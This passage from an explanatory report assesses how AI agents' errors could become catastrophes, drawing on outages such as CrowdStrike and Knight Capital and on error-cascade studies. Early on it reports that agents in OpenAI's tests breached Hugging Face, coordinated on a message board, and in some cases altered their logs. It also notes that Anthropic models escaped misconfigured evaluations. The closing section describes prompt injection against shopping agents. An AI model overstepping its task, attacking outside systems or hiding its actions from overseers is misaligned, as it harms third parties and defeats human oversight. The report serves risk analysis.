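and a message board lets that one tell the other 1,199. The rate is invented, and agents built on the same model would tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the figure. But the board turned a rare success into a common one, and an agent that refused, as one did, could not undo that. Nor did any of this require Hugging Face to trust the agents with anything.

### Other developers' tests

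Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models got out of tests and harmed organisations that were not involved in the testing. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three such organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, and cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on unsanctioned behaviour during its cyber tests. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions incidents involving the institute and Irregular, a firm that runs security tests for AI developers. OpenAI describes these incidents as separate from the July breach. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one OpenAI model or one package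 service, but all of these cases occurred in security tests in which agents were told to break into something.

This makes it hard to apply any rate from such tests to ordinary use. Even the July breach has no single rate. Of the agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, compared with about 58% of all agents that used the board at any time. METR says only that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, so the share of all agents that attacked Hugging Face was about 3.5% if there were 20,000 and 0.8% if there were 90,000. The right rate to use depends on whether an ordinary agent would ever come across such a board.

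The conditions were also unusual. The cyber filters were off, many of the tasks were impossible, and some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" system, in which another model checks risky commands before they run, on some of the July transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

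These results are preliminary and come from the company with the most to gain from them. They also concern the same benchmark, so they measure how much the safeguards help on hacking tasks, not how often an agent that maintains payroll servers would misbehave. Dividing the July rate by 100 would not give a reliable estimate for a business, because a payroll agent has no reason to attack a grader and seldom gets a task that nobody can solve. But the payroll agent in the earlier example had administrator rights over its own company's machines from its first day, while the agents at OpenAI needed several days and a series of previously unknown flaws to gain such rights over another company's machines.

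## How much damage have single faults done in other systems with wide authority?

Software with no ability to plan has already caused more than a billion dollars in losses from a single fault. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and cost the largest American companies alone an estimated $5.4 billion. Another fault cost a stockbroker $460 million in 45 minutes, and a third disrupted part of Amazon's cloud for more than 14 hours. People with the same kind of access can do as much harm. In 1995, losses run up by one trader bankrupted the bank Barings.

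### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, something went wrong with its router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated. According to its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with an update for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange.

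The router still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until it had filled the customer's whole order. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the filled shares and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders without stopping if anything switched it on again. The 2012 update replaced Power Peg with a new programme that reused its on-switch. But a technician forgot to copy the update to one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check.

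When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m. its systems sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alarms and the staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw shares accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any system that could block orders. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router, so its technicians tried to repair this one while it was still trading. At one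 point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the update could have prevented the failure. Knight had installed the update in stages, a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the new trading programme didn't start until 1 August, so the staged installation probably couldn't have revealed the fault. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle the SEC's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013).

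### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, is a program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch and block everything else on the machine. An error there can crash the whole computer instead of just one program. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack.

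CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash. Files of this type could specify 21 values for Falcon to compare, but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months, because the test files and the first four live updates all accepted anything in the 21st place. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out the first file that required something specific there. Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The program CrowdStrike used to check each file before release was written as if Falcon supplied all 21 values, so it passed this one.

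CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind, but neither protection applied to the small files. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers and waited an hour, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files as well.

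Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but did not repair those that had. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that someone had to apply the fix by hand on each machine, unless the company's IT staff could automate it. CrowdStrike introduced a faster, automated repair on 22 July. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again, a level within the normal weekly variation.

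Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. But many of the affected machines belonged to businesses that run critical services, such as airlines and hospitals.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An AWS outage in October 2025 involved ordinary automation and was much larger than the one linked to Kiro two months later. The fault began in DynamoDB, a database service that many customers and other AWS services depend on. Computers reach DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, an internet directory that returns a list of addresses.

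AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep this list current. The Planner writes new lists, and the Enactor puts them into the directory. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor so the work could continue if one failed.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but while it worked, a second Enactor installed a much newer list. The slow Enactor then overwrote that list with its old one. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up of outdated lists and deleted the one that had just gone into use. This left the directory entry empty, so nothing could make a new connection to DynamoDB's public address in that region. The Enactors couldn't repair the entry, so engineers had to do it manually.

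The engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours, but some customers had problems until the following afternoon. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and got stuck when it tried to reconnect to them all at once, a problem for which AWS had no procedure. Later that morning, automatic health checks began taking working equipment out of service, and engineers eventually had to switch off part of that protection.

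Most of the disruption was in one region, Northern Virginia, though a related defect blocked some users of another database service worldwide for about an hour and a half. *AWS Outage*, from heise online, reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. AWS's summary gives no figure for what customers lost.

### Barings, 1995

From 1992 Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London bank more than 230 years old. The bank allowed him to trade on small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which should have been fairly safe because he was supposed to match each purchase with a sale elsewhere. Instead he made large unauthorised bets on Japanese shares and bonds.

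Nick Leeson could hide his trading losses at Barings because he also controlled the back office, which records and settles trades. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) says that he altered the details of trades and kept the losses in secret accounts. Kenneth Clarke, then Britain's finance minister, told Parliament that Barings' own auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, but the bank hadn't acted on this (Hansard, 1995).

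Clarke said that Barings' losses from Leeson's trading were more than £20 million at the end of 1993, more than £200 million a year later, and £827 million after the collapse in February 1995. Closing Leeson's remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, while the group had only about £350 million in capital. A quarter of the losses came on a single day. If Barings had discovered the position at the end of 1994, it might have survived.

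Barings' head office missed plenty of warning signs. It sent money to Singapore without checking what the money was for. It thought it was lending more than £300 million to clients, although it held only about £31 million of their collateral. Managers also didn't ask how a supposedly low-risk business could make such high profits. The official inquiry blamed people who had failed to do their jobs and didn't consider the business especially complex.

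### Which losses reached a billion dollars?

| Case | Authority | Speed | Detection | Reversibility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Sending orders to US exchanges | 45 minutes | 97 emails before trading, not acted on | Knight closed its positions at a loss | Over $460 million |
| CrowdStrike | Updating software in the Windows kernel | 78 minutes until withdrawal | After computers crashed | Nearly complete in ten days, partly by hand | About $5.4 billion (estimate) |
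| AWS | Changing the addresses of a shared database | Immediate | Cause found in 50 minutes | Service back in under 15 hours | AWS gives no figure |
| Barings | Trading and settlement | Two and a half years, mostly the last two months | Audit warning in 1994, not acted on | None; the bank failed | £927 million |

Only CrowdStrike clearly meets the threshold as a single accident. *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (Parametrix, 2024) estimates the damage at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies except Microsoft, about a quarter of which had disruptions. The estimate leaves out smaller companies, foreign ones and the knock-on effects on other businesses. But it comes from a financial model published on 24 July, before the repairs were finished, and Parametrix has a commercial interest in high figures because it sells insurance against outages.

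Still, Parametrix's estimate would have to be more than five times too high for the true loss to be below $1 billion. Other firms' estimates also suggest a loss above $1 billion. Fortune (2024) reports that the insurance broker Guy Carpenter expected insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion, and the analytics firm CyberCube expected $400 million to $1.5 billion. Parametrix estimates that insurance usually covers 10–20% of large companies' losses in an outage. If that is roughly right, even Guy Carpenter's lowest figure implies a total loss of at least $1.5 billion.

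Hardly any of this was damage to property. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes the $5.4 billion as lost revenue and increased expenses, including $1.94 billion in healthcare and $860 million at airlines. The computers worked again once someone applied the fix. The Californian and New York laws count damage to property or its loss, so an outage that caused losses of five times the threshold might not reach it.

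Barings' loss also exceeded a billion dollars. Insterp's *Corporate Governance scandals* converts the £827 million figure to $1.3 billion, and at the same rate £927 million is nearly $1.5 billion. Neither conversion adjusts for inflation. But Leeson ran up the loss over two and a half years and hid it, so Barings is a poor example of a single accident. Knight's loss was less than half the billion-dollar threshold.

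The trading losses also harmed society less than their size suggests. When Knight overpaid for shares, the sellers gained, so much of the $460 million it lost went to other traders. By contrast, almost nobody gains when an airline cancels its flights or a hospital postpones appointments.

### Are such accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small failures combined in a way nobody had expected.

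According to AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government patient-safety website, Perrow's theory depends on two properties, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex, in his sense, if no operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do. It is tightly coupled if there is little time or slack to stop a process once it has started. A 1980 accident at Lake Peigneur in Louisiana involved both. The people running an oil rig and a salt mine under the lake hadn't understood how closely their operations were connected. The rig drilled into the mine, and the lake drained in about seven hours, though nobody died (Encyclopedia.com, *Normal Accidents*).

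Perrow called such accidents "normal" in his title because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. He distinguished them from accidents in which one part fails in a way the designers had anticipated. He also thought extra safeguards can make matters worse, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, the operators were testing a safety system when the reactor exploded.

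The AWS outage fits this theory well. Each Enactor did roughly what AWS had designed it to do, and the fault came from an unlikely overlap between copies that AWS had installed for safety. The health checks that removed working equipment are another example. Knight fits in part, because its technicians couldn't tell what the system was doing and made things worse with their repairs. Perrow pointed out that operators may do this, according to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management research.

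Tight coupling explains why the damage at Knight and CrowdStrike spread so fast, but the initial mistakes were avoidable. Knight missed a server, and an ordinary check would have found the mistake. CrowdStrike could have prevented its crash by testing the 21st value properly, or by having Falcon check that the value existed before reading it. Barings needed only to take control of the back office away from its trader.

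Researchers who study high-reliability organisations make a similar argument against Perrow. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with few serious accidents, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They found that staff trained constantly, reported small mistakes early and had backups for important jobs. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt flight operations. Knight was badly run by this standard because it had no rule for when to disconnect the router.

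Perrow's supporters reply that backups have drawbacks. People may check less carefully if they think someone else is checking, and managers may use an extra margin of safety to run the system faster. Both sides can cite air traffic control, because Perrow himself thought that better organisation and technology had made it less complex and less tightly coupled.

Neither theory is easy to disprove. Perrow gives no rate, so fifty years without an accident wouldn't refute him, and if a well-run organisation has a disaster, his opponents can say it wasn't so reliable. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, judges Perrow's 1999 warning about the Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates, to be slightly overblown in hindsight. Collins also concludes from Perrow's book that better management and incentives could make many complex systems safer. That seems right for three of these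 four cases, but it is less reassuring where one accident could be enormous, because careful management can make such an accident rare without ruling it out.

### What carries over to AI agents

As with the ten-line clean-up script, these losses depended much more on access than on intelligence. If an AI agent had written CrowdStrike's file and sent it to the same machines, the damage would have been the same. But very few programs have as much reach as CrowdStrike's update system, and the four cases are famous partly because losses on this scale are rare. They show how much damage one fault can do, but not how often an agent would cause such a fault.

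Supervision of AI agents can fail in the same ways. Knight's staff received 97 emails but had no rule for handling them, much as OpenAI's responders received an alarm in June 2026 and let the run continue. Barings is a warning against letting an agent keep the only record of its own actions, especially since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face altered their logs.

Testing is where agents differ most from this older software. Once CrowdStrike had corrected the number of values, that particular crash could not happen again. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same instruction on two occasions, or to two slightly different wordings, so a successful test doesn't settle the matter. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 0.3% of tasks. The chance that it passes 1,000 independent tests without a single mistake is

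0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. An agent that had passed all 1,000 could therefore still make 3,000 serious mistakes in its next million tasks. Real tasks also differ from tests, as Knight and CrowdStrike both found out with much simpler programs.

Recovery from an agent's fault could also be harder. Every computer that CrowdStrike crashed had the same fault, so one set of instructions repaired them all. An agent that chooses its own actions might delete a file on one server, change a password on the next and leave a third alone. People would have to find out what the agent had done to each machine before they could repair the damage.

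Agents are also better placed than the older programs to notice a fault. Power Peg could not detect that it had already filled a customer's order, and it would have kept buying until someone stopped it. A good agent in the same position would probably see that the numbers made no sense, and it might also read the 97 emails. It is less certain that the agent would then stop, since many of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on anyway.

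## How could one agent's error grow into a catastrophe?

Most of an agent's errors do little harm because the agent can't reach anything important, someone notices in time, or there is a good backup. An error becomes a catastrophe only if five things happen one after another: the agent makes a serious error, the error reaches a system that many people depend on, it spreads before anyone detects it, nobody stops it in time, and nobody can undo the effects.

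### What makes each step likelier

An agent that does more work makes a larger number of serious errors, even if its error rate stays the same. The rate can also rise during a long task, because the agent builds on its own earlier work. If the payroll agent decides in its tenth command that a live server is a test machine, every later command on that server will be based on that mistake. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model became less accurate on later steps after researchers put wrong steps into the record of its work. Larger models had the same problem, but the models that reasoned before answering did not. Many agents now reason this way, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

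Teams of agents can pass errors along. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study by Barrak of a team in which one agent planned the work, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. The risk is greater if agents hand over work in ordinary language, which leaves more ways to get something wrong than a fixed format does.

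An agent's error is more likely to reach a critical system if the agent can use a borrowed administrator account or passwords left where it can find them. The agent may also affect a critical system indirectly. For example, an electricity company's agent might maintain only the office network, but if the control room's screens also run on that network, a bad command could leave operators unable to see what the grid is doing.

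An error spreads further before anyone notices it if the agent works fast, acts on many identical machines, and does damage that is hard to see. A computer crash is obvious, but if a payroll agent slightly miscalculates everyone's tax, nobody may notice until the end of the year.

People may detect an error without stopping it, as OpenAI's response to the June alarm showed. They are slow to stop an agent if they don't know who has the authority to do so, or if stopping it would be disruptive. An engineer who sees a strange alarm may well decide to wait if stopping the agent would delay pay for 3 million workers.

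Recovery is harder if the backups depend on what the agent damaged, as they seemed to at PocketOS. Backups also can't repair physical damage, such as a burnt-out electrical transformer. Even a successful repair can come too late, as it did after CrowdStrike's faulty update. The last step is therefore better described as a failure to undo the effects before they cause catastrophic harm.

### A calculation with invented numbers

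Suppose an organisation's agents take 1,000,000 consequential actions a year, meaning actions that could do real damage if wrong. The numbers in this example are invented, and the table treats detecting an error and stopping it as one step.

| Step | Chance | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a serious error | 1 in 100,000 actions | 10 |
| The error reaches a critical system | 1% | 0.1 |
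| Nobody stops it in time | 10% | 0.01 |
| Nobody can undo the effects | 10% | 0.001 |

The organisation would cause an average of one catastrophe every thousand years. Most of the reduction in risk comes from the last two rows, which together lower it a hundredfold.

But, as with the two payroll servers, multiplying these chances works only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose an engineer gives the agent an administrator account that also controls the alarms, the off switch and the backups, and its serious errors disable all of them. Both 10% chances become 100%, so although the agent makes no more errors than before, there are now 0.1 catastrophes a year, or one every ten years.

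A few badly configured organisations can also account for most of the risk. If 5% of organisations have made this mistake and the rest have not, the average is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

catastrophes a year, and about five-sixths of that comes from the 5%. Their auditors might not notice anything wrong. A test of the alarm with the backups intact would succeed, and so would a test of the backups with the alarm intact.

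These numbers are almost certainly too high for ordinary companies. If 1,000 organisations each caused 0.1 catastrophes a year, there would be about 100 a year, and even a rate of 0.001 would mean about one a year. No deployed agent is known to have caused any. Probably very few agents yet have access to systems where a single error could cost a billion dollars, so the 1% in the second row is far too high for most of them. The true figure could rise quickly if operators of such systems started to use agents.

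### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost electricity. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada lost 18.9 million working hours. No AI agent was involved, but the event went through all the steps above, and a safeguard failed together with its backup.

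Operators try to run a grid so that it can lose any one line or power plant without overloading the rest. After a loss, the rules at the time gave them 30 minutes to prepare for the next one. This works only if they know about the loss. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, lost a generating unit at 13:31 and didn't check whether its part of the grid could survive another failure.

At about 14:14, the program that sounded alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The server running it failed at 14:41. As planned, the system moved the program to a backup server, but the program was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff received automatic messages about both failures but didn't tell the operators. At 15:08 the staff restarted the main server, and everything appeared to be running. They didn't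 ask the control room whether the alarms worked, and the alarms were still frozen.

FirstEnergy's operators didn't know their alarms had failed, so they took the silence to mean the grid was fine. When a neighbouring company phoned to report trouble on a line, they had no alarm or record of it. Over the afternoon, they relied on outdated information and discounted several such warnings.

At 15:05 the first of three major lines failed after touching a tree. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to all three, so these failures weren't independent either. As each line failed, its current moved to the others. The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check, but its computer model of the grid lacked current data on a line elsewhere in Ohio. MISO couldn't fully identify the danger until 16:04.

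Less than two minutes later, a protective device disconnected another major line. The line was so overloaded that the device's measurements looked like those of a distant short circuit, though there was none. The task force considers this the last moment when anyone could have prevented the cascade. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. People could not have intervened fast enough during those minutes, but they had had nearly two hours to act after the alarms failed.

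The alarm program wasn't strictly a single point of failure, since it could not have blacked out New York if FirstEnergy had trimmed its trees. The task force also blames the company's poor understanding of its own system and weak support from the regional coordinators. But the backup server gave almost no protection, because it inherited the fault it was supposed to guard against.

An AI agent in that control room might have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy's system was still collecting accurate measurements, and an agent could have read all of them every few seconds without waiting for an alarm. But if the company had told it to act only on alarms, the agent would have done nothing, like the operators.

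### When one error raises the chance of the next

Each line failure in Ohio made the next one more likely. Yan and colleagues apply the same idea to a single agent's errors to work out when a person should take over. They distinguish state incidents, in which the agent is wrong about the project or its surroundings, from action incidents, in which it tries to do something invalid. One coding agent looked for a script in the wrong folder, although an earlier search had shown where it was. About three minutes later, it reported that part of the set-up was missing, even though it had already seen that part in the code.

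Their model is a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of later events. The equation, written here as a sum over past incidents, is

λ_i(t) = μ_i(e) + Σ_j Σ_s φ_ij(t − s, e)

The left side, called the intensity, is the rate at which incidents of type i occur at time t. The baseline μ_i is the rate with no earlier incidents. For each earlier incident, of either type j and at time s, the double sum adds φ_ij, which is how much that incident still raises the rate of type i after a delay of t − s. This added risk fades over time. The effort a person puts into checking is e, which by assumption can reduce both the baseline and the added risk from earlier incidents.

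The total effect is easiest to see with one type of error. Suppose each error directly causes n further errors on average, with n below 1. The first error causes n others, those cause n² more, and so on. Counting the original, the average size of the whole cluster is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n)

which is 2 errors at n = 0.5 and 10 at n = 0.9. Raising n to 0.95 doubles the cluster again, to 20. At n = 1 or above the sum has no limit, and errors keep accumulating until something outside the process stops them. An agent's supervisor may therefore see little difference between a fairly safe arrangement and a dangerous one, since in both of them most errors cause at most one or two more.

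In the hypothetical calculation, n = 0.9 would turn 10 original errors a year into 100. If every error had the same 1% chance of reaching a critical system, the expected number of catastrophes would rise from 0.001 to 0.01 a year. In practice the increase might be smaller, because errors in one cluster often affect the same machine.

Yan and colleagues tested whether knowing about earlier errors helps to predict later ones. Their first dataset, AgentLogs, contains records of coding agents at work. They fitted the model to some of the sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. It scored 10.0 points higher (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6) than a similar model that did not use earlier errors, on a logarithmic scale of how well each predicted when errors occurred. This means it gave the observed timing a probability about 23,000 times higher overall, which is an average factor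 of about 1.2 per incident.

The other dataset, ODCV-Bench, covers 950 runs in which agents faced conflicting goals and rules. Basic failures, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, happened in 270 of 9,017 decisions. Knowing the history improved the prediction of these failures by 4.2 points per 1,000 decisions, with a 90% interval of 1.9 to 7.0.

Both results suggest that errors cluster, but not necessarily that one causes another. A hard task can produce five errors in a row because it is hard, and the model would still predict the later errors better by taking the first into account. The researchers acknowledge this and call their analysis exploratory. Only eight of the 78 AgentLogs sessions had more than one error, and on an earlier test set of 26 sessions, the improvement in predicting timing was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also warn against reading the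 fitted ODCV-Bench numbers as branching ratios, the technical name for n. This work therefore doesn't yet provide a value of n for real agents that could be used in the formula.

The rest of the paper uses a simulation in which a computer-controlled supervisor learns when to leave a project to an AI and when to hand it to a person, who costs more but can check the work. Higher scores are better. With the incident history, the learned policy scored −93.6 when the project began under AI control, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When the project began under human control, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping a person in charge throughout. Without the history, the same learning method scored −97.2 when the project began under human control, which was worse than never delegating to the AI.

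With the settings Yan and colleagues chose, n is about 0.5 if nobody checks the AI's work. They then varied the strength of the effect. In projects that began under AI control, a person was in charge 0.9% of the time at half the original strength, 46.4% at the original strength and 73.6% at one and a half times the original. When they made human control more expensive, the supervisor used it less, and the share of runs with a burst of at least three incidents rose from 37% to 57%. Using it less is sensible given the costs in the simulation, but a company wouldn't bear all the losses from a catastrophe that mainly harms other people, so it would have reason to check less than the public would want.

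The simulation assumes that checking reduces the knock-on effects and that the supervisor learns of every incident immediately. The second assumption would have been badly wrong at FirstEnergy. Simulated handovers also happen after a random delay, so the model isn't meant for emergencies that need an immediate stop. Earlier incidents in the model make later ones more frequent but never larger, so it leaves out an important route to catastrophe, where a harmless misreading leads to one enormous mistake.

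Studies of teams of agents conflict on whether errors grow. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted one error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many other agents adopted it. The error could spread rapidly when a measure of contagion, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, was above 1. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) compared the errors at the end of a chain of agents with those at the start. Yan and colleagues report that errors faded along the chains in that study, but some correct information disappeared too.

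The design of the team may explain much of the difference. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, studied six ways of organising agents. They measured how individual agents responded to errors and used this to predict how errors would affect the whole team. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method. If the method also works outside the laboratory, developers could identify the most fragile teams before using them. But the tests used knowledge and reasoning problems, in which a wrong answer causes no real damage.

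### Why most errors stay small

An agent usually has access only to the systems and data of the organisation that runs it. The PocketOS agent, for example, could not have deleted a competitor's data. The breach of Hugging Face was an exception, but it happened under unusual conditions. Customers can still suffer when a company's own systems fail, but most companies have too few customers for the losses to approach a billion dollars.

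Critical systems also vary. Hospitals use different software, and power companies have different equipment and weak points. The 2003 cascade stopped even though the grid was physically connected. The task force found that the surges weakened with distance and that denser, higher-voltage networks absorbed them. Areas that had broken away with enough power plants of their own, including most of New England, kept their electricity. Software doesn't have this damping, so a bad update is just as harmful to the last computer that receives it as to the first.

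People also improvise, as PocketOS's founder and AWS's engineers did, so any estimate that treats the first failure as final will exaggerate the damage. But improvisation needs time, people who still know how to do the work, and some idea of what has gone wrong. FirstEnergy's operators could have checked their measurements by hand, but for more than an hour they didn't know they needed to.

Together, these are good reasons to expect that only a tiny fraction of agents' errors will become catastrophes. These reasons are much weaker when one vendor's agent works for many critical organisations at once, because the vendor's access crosses the organisations' boundaries and makes their systems more alike, as CrowdStrike's did.

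Bales (2025) points out in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that a shared agent could make fewer errors than people and still cause larger losses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the staff of 100 power companies together make 100 serious errors a year, each costing $1 million. An agent shared by all 100 companies makes one serious error every five years, but it affects every company and costs $1 billion in total. Serious errors would be 500 times rarer, but the average annual loss would double from $100 million to $200 million. Bales gives no probabilities for such accidents and aims only to show that this kind of risk is plausible enough to study.

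### What mass casualties would require

For an agent's error to injure or kill large numbers of people, the agent would normally need to control physical equipment or medical treatment, either at many sites or at one exceptionally dangerous site. The people and mechanical devices that now prevent accidents would also have to be absent or unable to act. Bales mentions blackouts and hospital shutdowns as possible results of AI failures in critical infrastructure, but doesn't explain how such a failure would unfold.

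For one agent's error to cause a catastrophe in the electricity grid, companies would have to let the agent switch lines or change the settings of protective devices across a whole region without an operator's approval. The main danger would be a long blackout, especially in extreme heat or cold. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel, and suppliers need working pumps and roads to deliver it. An error that damaged large transformers would be much worse than one that only disconnected them, because crews can reconnect a transformer far faster than a factory can build a new one.

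Waterworks and chemical plants often have protections that don't depend on software, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure or a pump too small to deliver a lethal dose. An agent can't override these by changing a setting. The risk would grow if operators replaced them with software limits and gave the agent permission to change those limits. For an agent's error to cause a catastrophe in air traffic control, the agent would have to be directing aircraft with no controller or pilot able to overrule it.

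Hospitals might need the smallest change in how they use agents before an error could become catastrophic. An agent that arranges appointments can cause delays and missed treatment, which may be serious, but doctors and nurses can still treat the most urgent cases. Even a deliberate attack on hospital computers can cost well under a billion dollars. Bales cites WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The danger would be greater if hospitals let a shared agent set treatments directly.

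Suppose such an agent maintains the standard doses in the drug pumps of 300 hospitals, and it enters a dose ten times too high for one drug. Each hospital gives the drug to four patients a day, staff catch the mistake nine times in ten, and a day passes before anyone connects the cases. The number of overdoses is

300 × 4 × 0.1 = 120

If half of these patients died or were seriously injured, the total of 60 would exceed the threshold of 50 in the Californian and New York laws. At a single hospital, the same mistake would cause an average of 0.4 overdoses a day. Staff across all 300 hospitals would have caught it 1,080 times that day, but each person might have thought the mistake was limited to their own hospital.

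## How does this risk differ from fraud against consumers?

Fraud costs consumers billions of dollars a year, spread across many separate losses. If a shopping agent pays $500 to a fake store, its owner loses $500 and everyone else's money is safe. Banks, police and the agents' makers can react long before such losses add up to a catastrophe.

A personal agent can be the victim of a fraud or help commit one. It can be misled while shopping or paying for its owner. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a test of such attacks, assumes that the owner has authorised the agent to use stored payment details and can't step in once it starts. An outsider can then try to steer the purchase by hiding instructions in ordinary content such as a product review, which is called prompt injection. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) includes shops that quietly add items to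 the agent's cart. A criminal can also use an agent to talk people into paying.

### How much do people lose?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a database of fraud reports. Consumers submitted 3 million of them in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Reported losses in 2024 were $12.5 billion, according to FTC data. About half of the 2025 losses came from investment scams. Most victims never report the fraud, and the FTC estimates that the true cost in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

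An average loss per report would be misleading, because many people who report a scam have lost nothing and a few have lost very large sums. The most common kind is the imposter scam, in which the scammer poses as a bank, a business or an official. Quartz (2026) reports that about four in five people who complained of one in 2025 lost no money, and that the median loss among the rest was $700. Losses from investment scams are much larger. The FTC puts the average at over $10,000. *Top Ten Scams of 2025* (2026) gives a median of $30,000, but it covers only 1,376 complaints about scams of all kinds.

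The FBI's count is broader than the FTC's because it includes online crimes other than fraud. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports about a million complaints, including 453,000 about fraud, which accounted for $17.7 billion in losses. The FBI also passes complaints to the FTC's database, so the two agencies' totals overlap and can't be added together.

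In 2025, the FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI separately for the first time. It received over 22,000, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 4% of all reported losses, and roughly $40,000 per complaint. The FBI acknowledged that the true figure could be higher, and victims often can't tell whether AI produced a voice or a photograph. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) estimates AI-related losses at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. Its estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so it probably applied the same multiplier to both. Neither figure shows how many cases involved an agent, or how many of the frauds would have worked without AI.

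### Can a shopping agent spot a scam?

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents buy from other agents. Each buying agent looked for a restaurant or contractor that offered what its customer wanted, exchanged messages with the sellers' agents and paid for one of their offers. To test manipulation, the researchers put misleading text in some businesses' descriptions. Some of it imitated dishonest advertising, with invented awards and reviews, and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. The rest was prompt injection, including a fake emergency notice that the FBI was investigating competitors for card fraud.

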